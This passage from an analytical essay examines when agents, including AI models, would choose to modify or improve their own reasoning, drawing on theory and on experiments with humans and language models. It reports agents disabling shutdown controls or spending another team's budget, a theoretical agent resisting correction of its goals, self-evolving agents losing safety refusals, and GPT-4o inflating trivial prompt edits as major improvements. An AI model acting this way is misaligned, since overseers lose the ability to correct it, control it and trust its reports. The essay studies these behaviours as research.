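With b = 1, K = 50, v = 10 and δ = 0.99, the agent should accept a risk of at most 4.5 per cent. A more patient agent, with δ closer to 1, should accept more risk, but the limit stays below b/(v + b), about 9 per cent here, because the loss lasts as long as the gain.

An agent with unbounded goals might still take such risks repeatedly. Suppose each of 20 improvements raises its output by 10 per cent and has a 5 per cent chance of ruining its goals. Each one is worth making, since 0.95 × 1.1 is more than 1. After all 20, the agent has only a 36 per cent chance of having kept its original goals, but its expected output, measured by those goals, is 2.4 times what it was. An agent that is easy to please, in Tarsney's sense, has less to gain and should stop taking such risks much sooner.

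### Three ways to judge a change to oneself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent that can freely rewrite itself will do so harmfully. In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also picks the program or the goals that will choose its next action. They compare three kinds of agent:

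- A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by the goals it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals, but predicts it as if its present program would stay in charge.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present goals and correctly predicts what its altered self would do.

Their example is a chess program that enters its moves through a text interface. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Suppose the program expects to win six of its next ten games without the change, and would win none with it because it would rate all moves equally.

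| Agent | Value of leaving its goals alone | Value of sending the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. The realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every program it later adopts will also choose perfectly by the original goals, in every situation the agent reaches. A program that does worse has a lower value by those goals, so a perfect agent never picks it. They conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goals.

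"Harmless" here means harmless to the goals the agent already has. If its designers gave it the wrong goals, a realistic agent will resist correction. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, and so learn less, because trying uncertain options just to learn about them typically lowers expected utility.

The theorem assumes that the agent reasons perfectly from the start and knows what each modification would do. But any agent that could gain from better reasoning makes mistakes, and it might make one about the modification itself.

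### How small errors can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that make such mistakes. They call an agent an ε-optimizer if the total discounted utility of the course it chooses is within ε of the best available. The agent gets utility between 0 and 1 in each period, so with a discount factor δ of 0.99 it can get at most 100 in total. If ε is 0.1, the agent's choice falls short of the best by at most a thousandth of that maximum.

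If the agent is going to fall short by L from period t onwards, this counts at the start as a loss of only δ^(t−1) × L. An ε-optimizer tolerates any loss up to ε, so L can be as large as

ε/δ^(t−1)

until it reaches 1/(1 − δ), which is everything the agent could get. In this example, the possible shortfall grows from 0.1 at the start to 1 after about 229 periods, 10 after 458 and the full 100 after 687.

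For example, the rod-cutting machine might install an update that makes it ruin every rod after the 688th. At the start, this counts as a loss of slightly less than 0.1, which is within the machine's margin of error. A machine that couldn't modify itself, and kept every later decision within the same margin, would never fall more than 0.1 short. Self-modification makes the damage possible because a slightly careless agent can hand control to a very careless successor. The damage can also come sooner if the agent is less patient. With δ at 0.9 and the same ε, the agent could lose everything in every period after the 44th.

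Limited knowledge alone doesn't have this effect. An agent that optimises perfectly but is slightly wrong about the world, the correct goals or the correct discount factor will adopt only successors that are best according to the same slightly mistaken picture, so its 500th program is no worse than its first. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.001 in each period, it can lose at most 0.2 of the possible 100, however long it runs. But a loss that doesn't grow over time can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for each next observation are off by up to 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 18.

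These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The agent also regards the distant damage as a tiny loss, so their result gives the agent's owners a stronger reason to forbid self-modification than it gives the agent to decline it. They ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that its reasoning about those errors would contain errors too.

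### When better training produces different goals

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to. He imagines a machine that was rewarded in training for making paperclips but learned to value bending metal into the shape of paperclips. If it trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may find that casting is faster than bending and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but by the first machine's goals it would be wasting metal.

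Salib cites an experiment with a similar result. Researchers rewarded a program for opening chests in a world where keys were scarce and opening a chest used one up. When they moved the program to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys.

Building a separate, more capable system carries the same risk as changing oneself. Even an exact copy can become a rival if each machine values only the metal it bends itself. Salib considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk improvement, although a mind that ran much faster might develop new priorities.

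Salib expects AIs to recognise these risks first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn how to ensure that a successor shares their goals. They would therefore stop at roughly human level until they had learned this. Rapid progress at AI companies is weak evidence against this prediction, because people there decide which models to train. But even if Salib is right, the pause would be temporary, and the AIs would have a strong reason to spend it studying how minds like their own acquire goals.

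In current systems, a change that improves performance can alter unrelated behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 per cent before this to 54.4 per cent with its notes available, although the underlying language model was unchanged.

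*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory or tools with identical assistants that couldn't. The self-modifying assistants completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison, but they also failed safety tests that the unmodified ones passed. One assistant disclosed access information unnecessarily because of an instruction that had been useful in an earlier task. The researchers searched for tasks that would expose such failures, so their results show that the failures occur but not how often. Both experiments measure behaviour that designers want, which may not match any final goal of the system, but they show that an agent can't assume an improvement will leave everything else unchanged.

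### Proof before every change

The most cautious response is to make no change without a proof that it is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that works this way. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, what it knows about its environment, its utility function and the cost of every computation. One cycle runs as follows:

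1. While the machine works on its problems, the proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs.
2. One of these programs writes a candidate rewrite of the machine's software and tries to prove a theorem about it. The theorem states that switching to the rewrite at a certain time has higher expected utility than continuing with the present software.
3. A checking routine confirms that the proof ends in a theorem of this form and that the time for the switch hasn't already passed.
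4. The machine hands control to the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that keeps its present software also keeps looking for better rewrites. If a rewrite is worth 110 and further searching is worth 120 on average, the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber therefore calls each change globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources. The comparison also accounts for the time spent thinking, because the utility function counts time spent on proofs.

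Finding the required proof can take an extremely long time. If the proof-generating programs use ten possible instructions, the initial searcher spends only about one part in 10¹² of its time on any given 12-instruction program. A program that would finish in a millisecond if run alone could then take more than 30 years. The machine may later adopt a faster way to search, but it must first find a proof that the new method is faster.

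The machine also has to forgo every improvement whose value it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a real machine will run out of time or memory long before it reaches that limit. Some changes are easy to justify, such as doubling the speed of a routine it uses constantly. But the machine usually has to test a new way of learning to find out whether it works better in a messy environment.

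### Evidence instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* dropped the requirement to prove that a change helps as "impractical", so its coding agent tests each new version instead. Testing saves much time but lets in changes that only seem to help. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) simulated systems that considered 40 changes in a row. At one accuracy setting, 76.5 per cent of the systems that relied on a quick test of eight tasks adopted at least one change that was no improvement.

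They instead propose fixing the total risk in advance and dividing it among all the attempts. Suppose a machine must have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help, and a 95 per cent chance of accepting one that raises its average score by ten percentage points. Under one of their simpler rules, about 2,700 paired comparisons of the old and new versions are enough at the first attempt, and about 5,500 at the hundredth. For a gain of one percentage point, the machine needs a hundred times as many.

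This gives a rational agent a reason to stop improving itself at some point, even if making the improvements takes no resources. A gain one-tenth as large is worth one-tenth as much but takes a hundred times as much evidence to confirm. Under this rule, it is worth confirming only if the value of the agent's future work, relative to the resources each test uses, is a thousand times as high.

More testing doesn't solve every problem. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) warns that a measured gain is not enough if the range of changes an agent can reach keeps growing faster than its data. If an agent tries 1,000 variants that each have an even chance of solving each of the same 100 tasks, the best will solve about 66 by luck. Wu and colleagues avoid this by requiring fresh evidence for each candidate, and they don't let the machine rewrite its own tests. Even then, the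 evidence covers only what the tests measure. Many of the changes that made the assistants in *SEABench* less safe would have passed a test of task completion.

### When advice is cheaper than intelligence

An agent can avoid many of these risks by getting better judgement from an outside source instead of modifying its own mind. Whether Bostrom's exception for agents with expert advice applies depends on how often the agent needs the advice and how reliable the adviser is.

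Suppose the chess robot could give up two wins to develop its own scouting ability, as good as that of an 80 per cent scout. If hiring scouts instead takes 0.05 wins per report, the robot gives up less by hiring as long as it needs fewer than 40 reports. If checking each report takes another 0.05 wins, that limit falls to 20. An agent therefore does better to build an ability when it often faces the same kind of question, and to hire when it has many different questions that each come up rarely. A tool falls in between, since the agent has to learn how to use it and fit it into its other work, but only once.

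Doubt about a scout's honesty can matter more than the scout's fee. An honest scout's report is worth 0.5 wins. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the opponent has bribed the scout to report "not studied" whatever the truth, the report is worth only 0.2 wins. Finding out for certain whether the scout is honest would raise this to 0.35, so the robot should be willing to give up as much as 0.15 wins to find out.

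Some advice is easy to check, such as the combination to a safe, which an agent can simply try. But an agent that asks for a 50-year plan may not be able to judge the answer without much of the expertise it hoped to avoid acquiring. Current AI agents often fail at much simpler checks. When Shao and colleagues gave agents tools from the internet that looked useful but contained malicious code, the agents failed to identify and reject them nearly 93 per cent of the time.

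A substitute such as a calculator or a weather-prediction program has no plans of its own that could conflict with the agent's. If the agent instead relies on a separate system with the planning ability it wanted for itself, that system might have conflicting plans, which brings back Salib's problem. An agent could begin with simple tools and use them to check more ambitious changes.

### Does the demand for thinking go away?

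One can reply, largely correctly, that an agent that hires an expert still wants more capable thinking at its disposal and only gets it from outside its own mind. Asking an expert is a way of gathering information, so it counts as cognitive self-improvement in the broad sense. The expert also needs time and hardware to produce the answer.

Substitutes for self-modification weaken the prediction that each capable agent will rebuild its own mind, but not the claim that better cognition is useful. They also change how much thinking agents do in total. If 100 machines face the same design problem and solving it takes 50 units of thinking, they use 5,000 units working separately but only 50 if they share one solution, or 0.5 per machine. Sharing also makes it worthwhile to solve problems that would gain each machine only the equivalent of 1 unit, which none of them would have tackled alone.

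Bostrom's sea squirt is a different case because it has much less use for complex information processing once it has settled on its rock. It therefore doesn't use anyone else's thinking to replace the part of its brain that it digests.

A machine with a settled routine could also weigh the value of keeping its computers against the value of using them for something else. Suppose it has finished designing its factories and still has 100 tonnes of computers that it could melt down into paperclips. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a future fault that would waste 1,000 tonnes of metal, and only those computers could prevent it, keeping them saves 50 tonnes on average. That is less than the 100 tonnes the machine would get by melting them down, so it should melt them down. If the chance is 20 per cent, keeping them saves 200 tonnes on average, so it should keep them running.

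## How people and AI systems behave when thinking is costly

People are the most capable reasoners anyone has observed at length, and many of them do little to improve their reasoning. Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors counted this against Omohundro's argument, noting that people rarely try to become more rational and that some give up cognitive ability for other pleasures. A few people avoid learning on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit would make people fitter to act for Satan.

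An online commenter replied that costs explain much of this. Learning takes time that people could spend earning, lives, and especially working lives, are short, and almost everyone discounts the future by at least 5 per cent a year. The commenter also denied that trading reasoning ability for pleasure counts against Omohundro. If reasoning is only a means, an agent should give up some of it for something it values for its own sake, just as people give up money for a trip to Tahiti.

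We can see the limits of this reply by working out when a lasting improvement breaks even. Suppose a course of study costs one year's income and adds a tenth of that income in every later year. The table gives the present value of the gain in years of income, so the course is worth taking where the figure is above 1.

| Discount rate | Ten working years left | Forty years left | No end |
|---|---|---|---|
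| 1% a year | 0.95 | 3.28 | 10.00 |
| 5% a year | 0.77 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 15% a year | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Someone with ten working years left should decline the course at any of these discount rates. At 15 per cent, even someone who could work forever should decline it, because they give so little weight to gains far in the future.

The commenter's explanation is therefore plausible for many people, but it defends Omohundro by accepting the objection from cost. It is also too easy to give, because one can imagine a cost behind almost any refusal to learn. Someone else in the discussion objected that because Omohundro had cited people who want to improve themselves as support, people who don't want to should count as evidence against him. Experiments are a better test, because researchers can change the reward for thinking and record what people do.

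### Higher pay and better answers

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, ran such a test with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some students could earn a bonus of 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer. Others could earn 13,000 shillings, slightly more than the median participant's monthly income. The questions came from four kinds of problem that people often get wrong:

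- Base rates. One per cent of the women screened at a certain age have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of those who have it and 9.6 per cent of those who don't. Students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is about 8 per cent. Most people's estimates are far too high.
- Card selection. Students chose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The right choice is the even number and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one.
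- Misleading intuitions. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting price for the ball is 10 shillings, and the right one is 5.
- Anchoring. Students compared a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, with an arbitrary number, and then estimated it. The arbitrary number tends to pull the estimate towards it.

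Students spent 39 per cent longer on each question when offered the high bonus than when offered the ordinary one. On questions like the bat-and-ball problem, the share of correct answers rose from 38 to about 48 per cent. Scores on the other types of question did not improve by more than chance could explain. On the base-rate problem above, 11 per cent answered correctly for the ordinary bonus and 8 per cent for the high one. The experimental economists and students whom Enke and colleagues asked to predict the results had expected performance to rise by about a quarter.

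Restating a problem helped much more than raising the pay. When the base-rate problem used whole numbers of women and a diagram, 26 per cent of answers were correct instead of 11. When the card rule became a bar's minimum drinking age, 57 per cent were correct instead of 14. Students therefore gained much more from a better way of looking at the problem than from thinking longer in the same way. This fits Omohundro's emphasis on lasting changes to the reasoner, although the experiment gave students no chance to acquire one.

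It is harder to tell whether the students stopped thinking at the right time. Within each payment level, an extra minute on a question was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy. Only one of a student's two bonus questions counted, so if the extra minute caused the gain, it was worth about 65 shillings when a correct answer paid 13,000 and 0.65 when it paid 130. Someone who earned the median income in 160 hours of work would make 1.25 shillings a minute. By that standard, students were right not to think longer for 130 shillings but stopped too early for 13,000. None used all of the 100 minutes available.

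But the extra time may not have caused the gain, and most students saw little reason to keep thinking. Their average confidence on the card problems was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7. An agent uses its own beliefs to estimate the value of thinking longer, so an agent that is confident in a wrong answer will see almost no value in it, whatever the stakes. Enke and colleagues think their results cast doubt on theories that treat biases as a sensible way to save effort, because those theories predict that biases will shrink as the pay rises.

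Rational inattention, the economic theory of how agents decide what to notice, describes behaviour better when looking harder reliably helps. In a typical laboratory task, a screen shows 100 balls, either 49 or 51 of them red. People earn money for choosing the right number and can take as long as they like. They are right about 70 per cent of the time. If the cost of attention is proportional to the information they take in, measured by entropy, doubling the reward should square the odds of a correct answer. Odds of 7 to 3 would become 49 to 9, or 84 per cent correct, and quadrupling the reward would raise accuracy to about 97 per cent.

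Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people adjust their attention to rewards as the theory predicts, but not according to this formula. A model fits their data better if it lets accuracy respond to rewards at a different rate and makes some possibilities harder to tell apart than others. Under the simple formula, telling 49 red balls from 51 is no harder than telling 10 from 90.

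### Paying for easier thinking

People can also misjudge how much they would gain from thinking better. In several experiments, *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) varied the pay for accuracy and measured how much participants would give up to make the task easier. If an easier version raises someone's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, then paying a dollar more for each correct answer should make that version worth about ten cents more per question to them. In every experiment, demand for easier versions rose with the pay, but by less than it would have if participants had correctly understood how much effort attention took them. Experience and feedback did not always correct the mistake.

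*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the disadvantage of having less time for later ones. Highly skilled players stopped thinking when the two were equal at the margin, as they should. Less skilled players spent too long on their moves. Players of any strength could also divide their time poorly when they had little left. Among these players, greater ability went with stopping at a better time rather than always wanting to think longer.

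### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can often choose how much reasoning a model writes, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. More reasoning usually improves the answers, but in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it makes them worse.

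In one task, researchers told models that you have an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning budget increased. The researchers also let models choose how long to reason, and ranked five answers to each question by length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right 70 per cent of the time and its longest 30 per cent. Long answers may partly result from confusion, but this can't explain Claude's decline, because the researchers set its reasoning budget in that test.

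The models reasoned for longer as the number of distractions in a question rose, even though the answer was always two. They also gave elaborate answers to trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one that gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked only how many rooms there were. Gema and colleagues suspect that training has rewarded models for recognising familiar problems. If so, the length of a model's reasoning reflects a learned association between how a question looks and how hard it is, rather than an estimate of how much more reasoning would help.

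Other failures had different causes. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. In their longest attempts at logic puzzles, models tended to try every arrangement and to doubt sound deductions.

An agent that expects longer reasoning to mislead it should stop reasoning, even if continuing would take no extra time or compute. But models that did worse with longer reasoning on some problems stayed highly accurate with it on ordinary arithmetic tests, and newer models have made better decisions by thinking longer on some much harder tasks.

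### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in AI research. The model plans an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the results to plan the next one. Each attempt at one of the eight open-ended problems may use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

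Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so a result that took the expert 40 hours of chip time would take Opus about 17. The estimate ranges from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the ratio differs greatly between problems. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months.

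These figures measure how well a model uses experiments, not how well it limits its thinking. Tokens did not count towards the 40 hours. A model could think while an experiment was running without delaying anything, just as a chess robot can think during its opponent's turn. If the model had been weighing the drawbacks of thinking under these rules, it would have kept thinking during experiments for as long as that was useful.

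Claude Opus 5.0 did not use all the thinking available to it. Its efficiency rose when the researchers gave it a higher reasoning setting. At the highest setting, they then kept the model from going idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results in advance, list reasons to abandon an experiment, and search the literature more widely. Its efficiency rose by another 38 per cent, although the uncertainty range includes no gain. The model's usual stopping point was therefore probably too early for the task, and the cost of thinking can't explain why it stopped there.

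The usual stopping point may have been about right for whoever paid the bill. The extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53 per cent, or very roughly $140. If the 38 per cent gain is real, it saved about 11 hours of chip time, worth less than $30 at the researchers' price of $2.50 an hour. Extra thinking is worth the money when it replaces expensive experiments, so if each experiment had needed 100 chips, the same saving would have been worth about $2,750.

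The models also passed up some useful information. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. But when the researchers withheld the scoring method on four problems, both models they tested built their own tests in almost every run. This is good evidence that current agents will gather information as a means to an assigned goal, but it doesn't show that they weigh its value against the effort of getting it.

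In drug discovery and genomics, models are less good at choosing what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents the records that real laboratories had when they made a decision, and graded the agents' proposals against what the laboratories did. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus almost 35. This doesn't show whether Opus would have done worse with less time. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge, so part of their difficulty, like that of the students in Nairobi, was seeing what mattered.

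### Which searches are worth making

An agent that searches the web faces a simpler decision, because the tokens a search uses can be counted and the answer is right or wrong. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *SearchHorizonBench*, saved an agent's state partway through a question and ran it repeatedly from there, sometimes making it answer at once and sometimes letting it search. On 400 questions, searching raised the share of correct answers from 69.4 to 73.6 per cent and the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. At $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost a little over half a cent per question. At that price, searching every time is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth more than about 14 cents.

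An agent could do better by searching only when it helps. When asked where Leonard Nathan was born, one agent was right in one of four attempts without searching and in all four when it searched. Across a larger set of questions, the gain from searching had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. But a language model's forecasts of the gain were less accurate than assuming the average gain for every question. Statistical methods trained on as many as 1,100 questions also explained almost none of the variation in the gain.

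Predicting whether the agent would answer correctly was much easier, but that doesn't establish whether searching would help. A search is useless if the agent already knows the answer or would fail to find it, so the agent needs to know whether searching could improve its answer. Because Ning and colleagues ran both options on every question, their results show what searching is worth, not what agents would choose. The results suggest that a rule such as "always search" may be hard to improve on, even for an agent that tries to judge whether each search is worthwhile.

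Designers can build agents to weigh burdens against benefits. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues gave agents a procedure for deciding whether to ask a user for more details by comparing the expected gain from an answer with the burden on the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the procedure did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. These agents ask fewer questions when each one burdens the user more, but only because their designers included that burden in the calculation.

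### The missing test of self-improvement

To test Omohundro's prediction directly, researchers could give an agent a goal, offer it a lasting improvement to its reasoning, tell it how much of its budget the improvement would use, and vary how many tasks lay ahead. Suppose the improvement uses 20 units of the budget and saves one unit on each later task. The agent should accept it with 100 tasks left and decline it with ten. If it made the same choice in both cases, it would not be correctly weighing the units used against the units saved, whatever reasons it gave.

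A limited search found no experiment of this kind. In *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents took shortcuts such as using another team's budget or disabling shutdown controls in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs. They did so more often when they could not otherwise complete the task, but none of the seven tasks offered an agent better reasoning.

The closest experiment, reported in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new one, test it in conversations, adopt or reject it, and announce that it had finished. Stroganov asked the models to make themselves better in some runs and happier in others. In the rest, the models had no assigned goal and could stop at once.

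All 18 runs without a goal still produced at least one new prompt. A model trained to use whatever tools it receives would probably do the same, even without a drive to improve itself.

The choice of model affected when a run stopped more than the instructions did. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped by themselves in all nine of their runs, usually after a few changes. GPT-4o stopped by itself in only one of nine. Seven of its other runs reached the usual limit of 20 rounds, and the last still had not stopped when Stroganov extended it to 101 rounds.

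Changes cost nothing in this experiment, so costs can't explain why the models behaved differently. Opus held about 14 test conversations for each new version and rejected 72 per cent of its drafts, while GPT-4o held about three and rejected 4 per cent. Opus once said it had stopped because it found no clear failures and no change that would help. That is a sound reason to stop when changes are free, but a model's explanation may not describe what caused its behaviour. The two Claude models and GPT-4o each behaved much the same whatever their instructions, which suggests they were following habits from training more than making a fresh calculation each time. GPT-5.1 and Grok-4 did respond to their instructions. GPT-5.1 stopped in all three runs without a goal but in none where it was asked to make itself happier, and Grok-4 stopped in every run except the three where it was asked to make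 itself better. Because changes were free, these differences don't show that either model was weighing costs.

GPT-4o's long run resembles the no-limit claim, but the model was hardly improving. It described the change from round 49 to round 50 as a significant improvement in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation, but it had kept the same eight sections and mostly replaced adjectives and headings. For example, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded".
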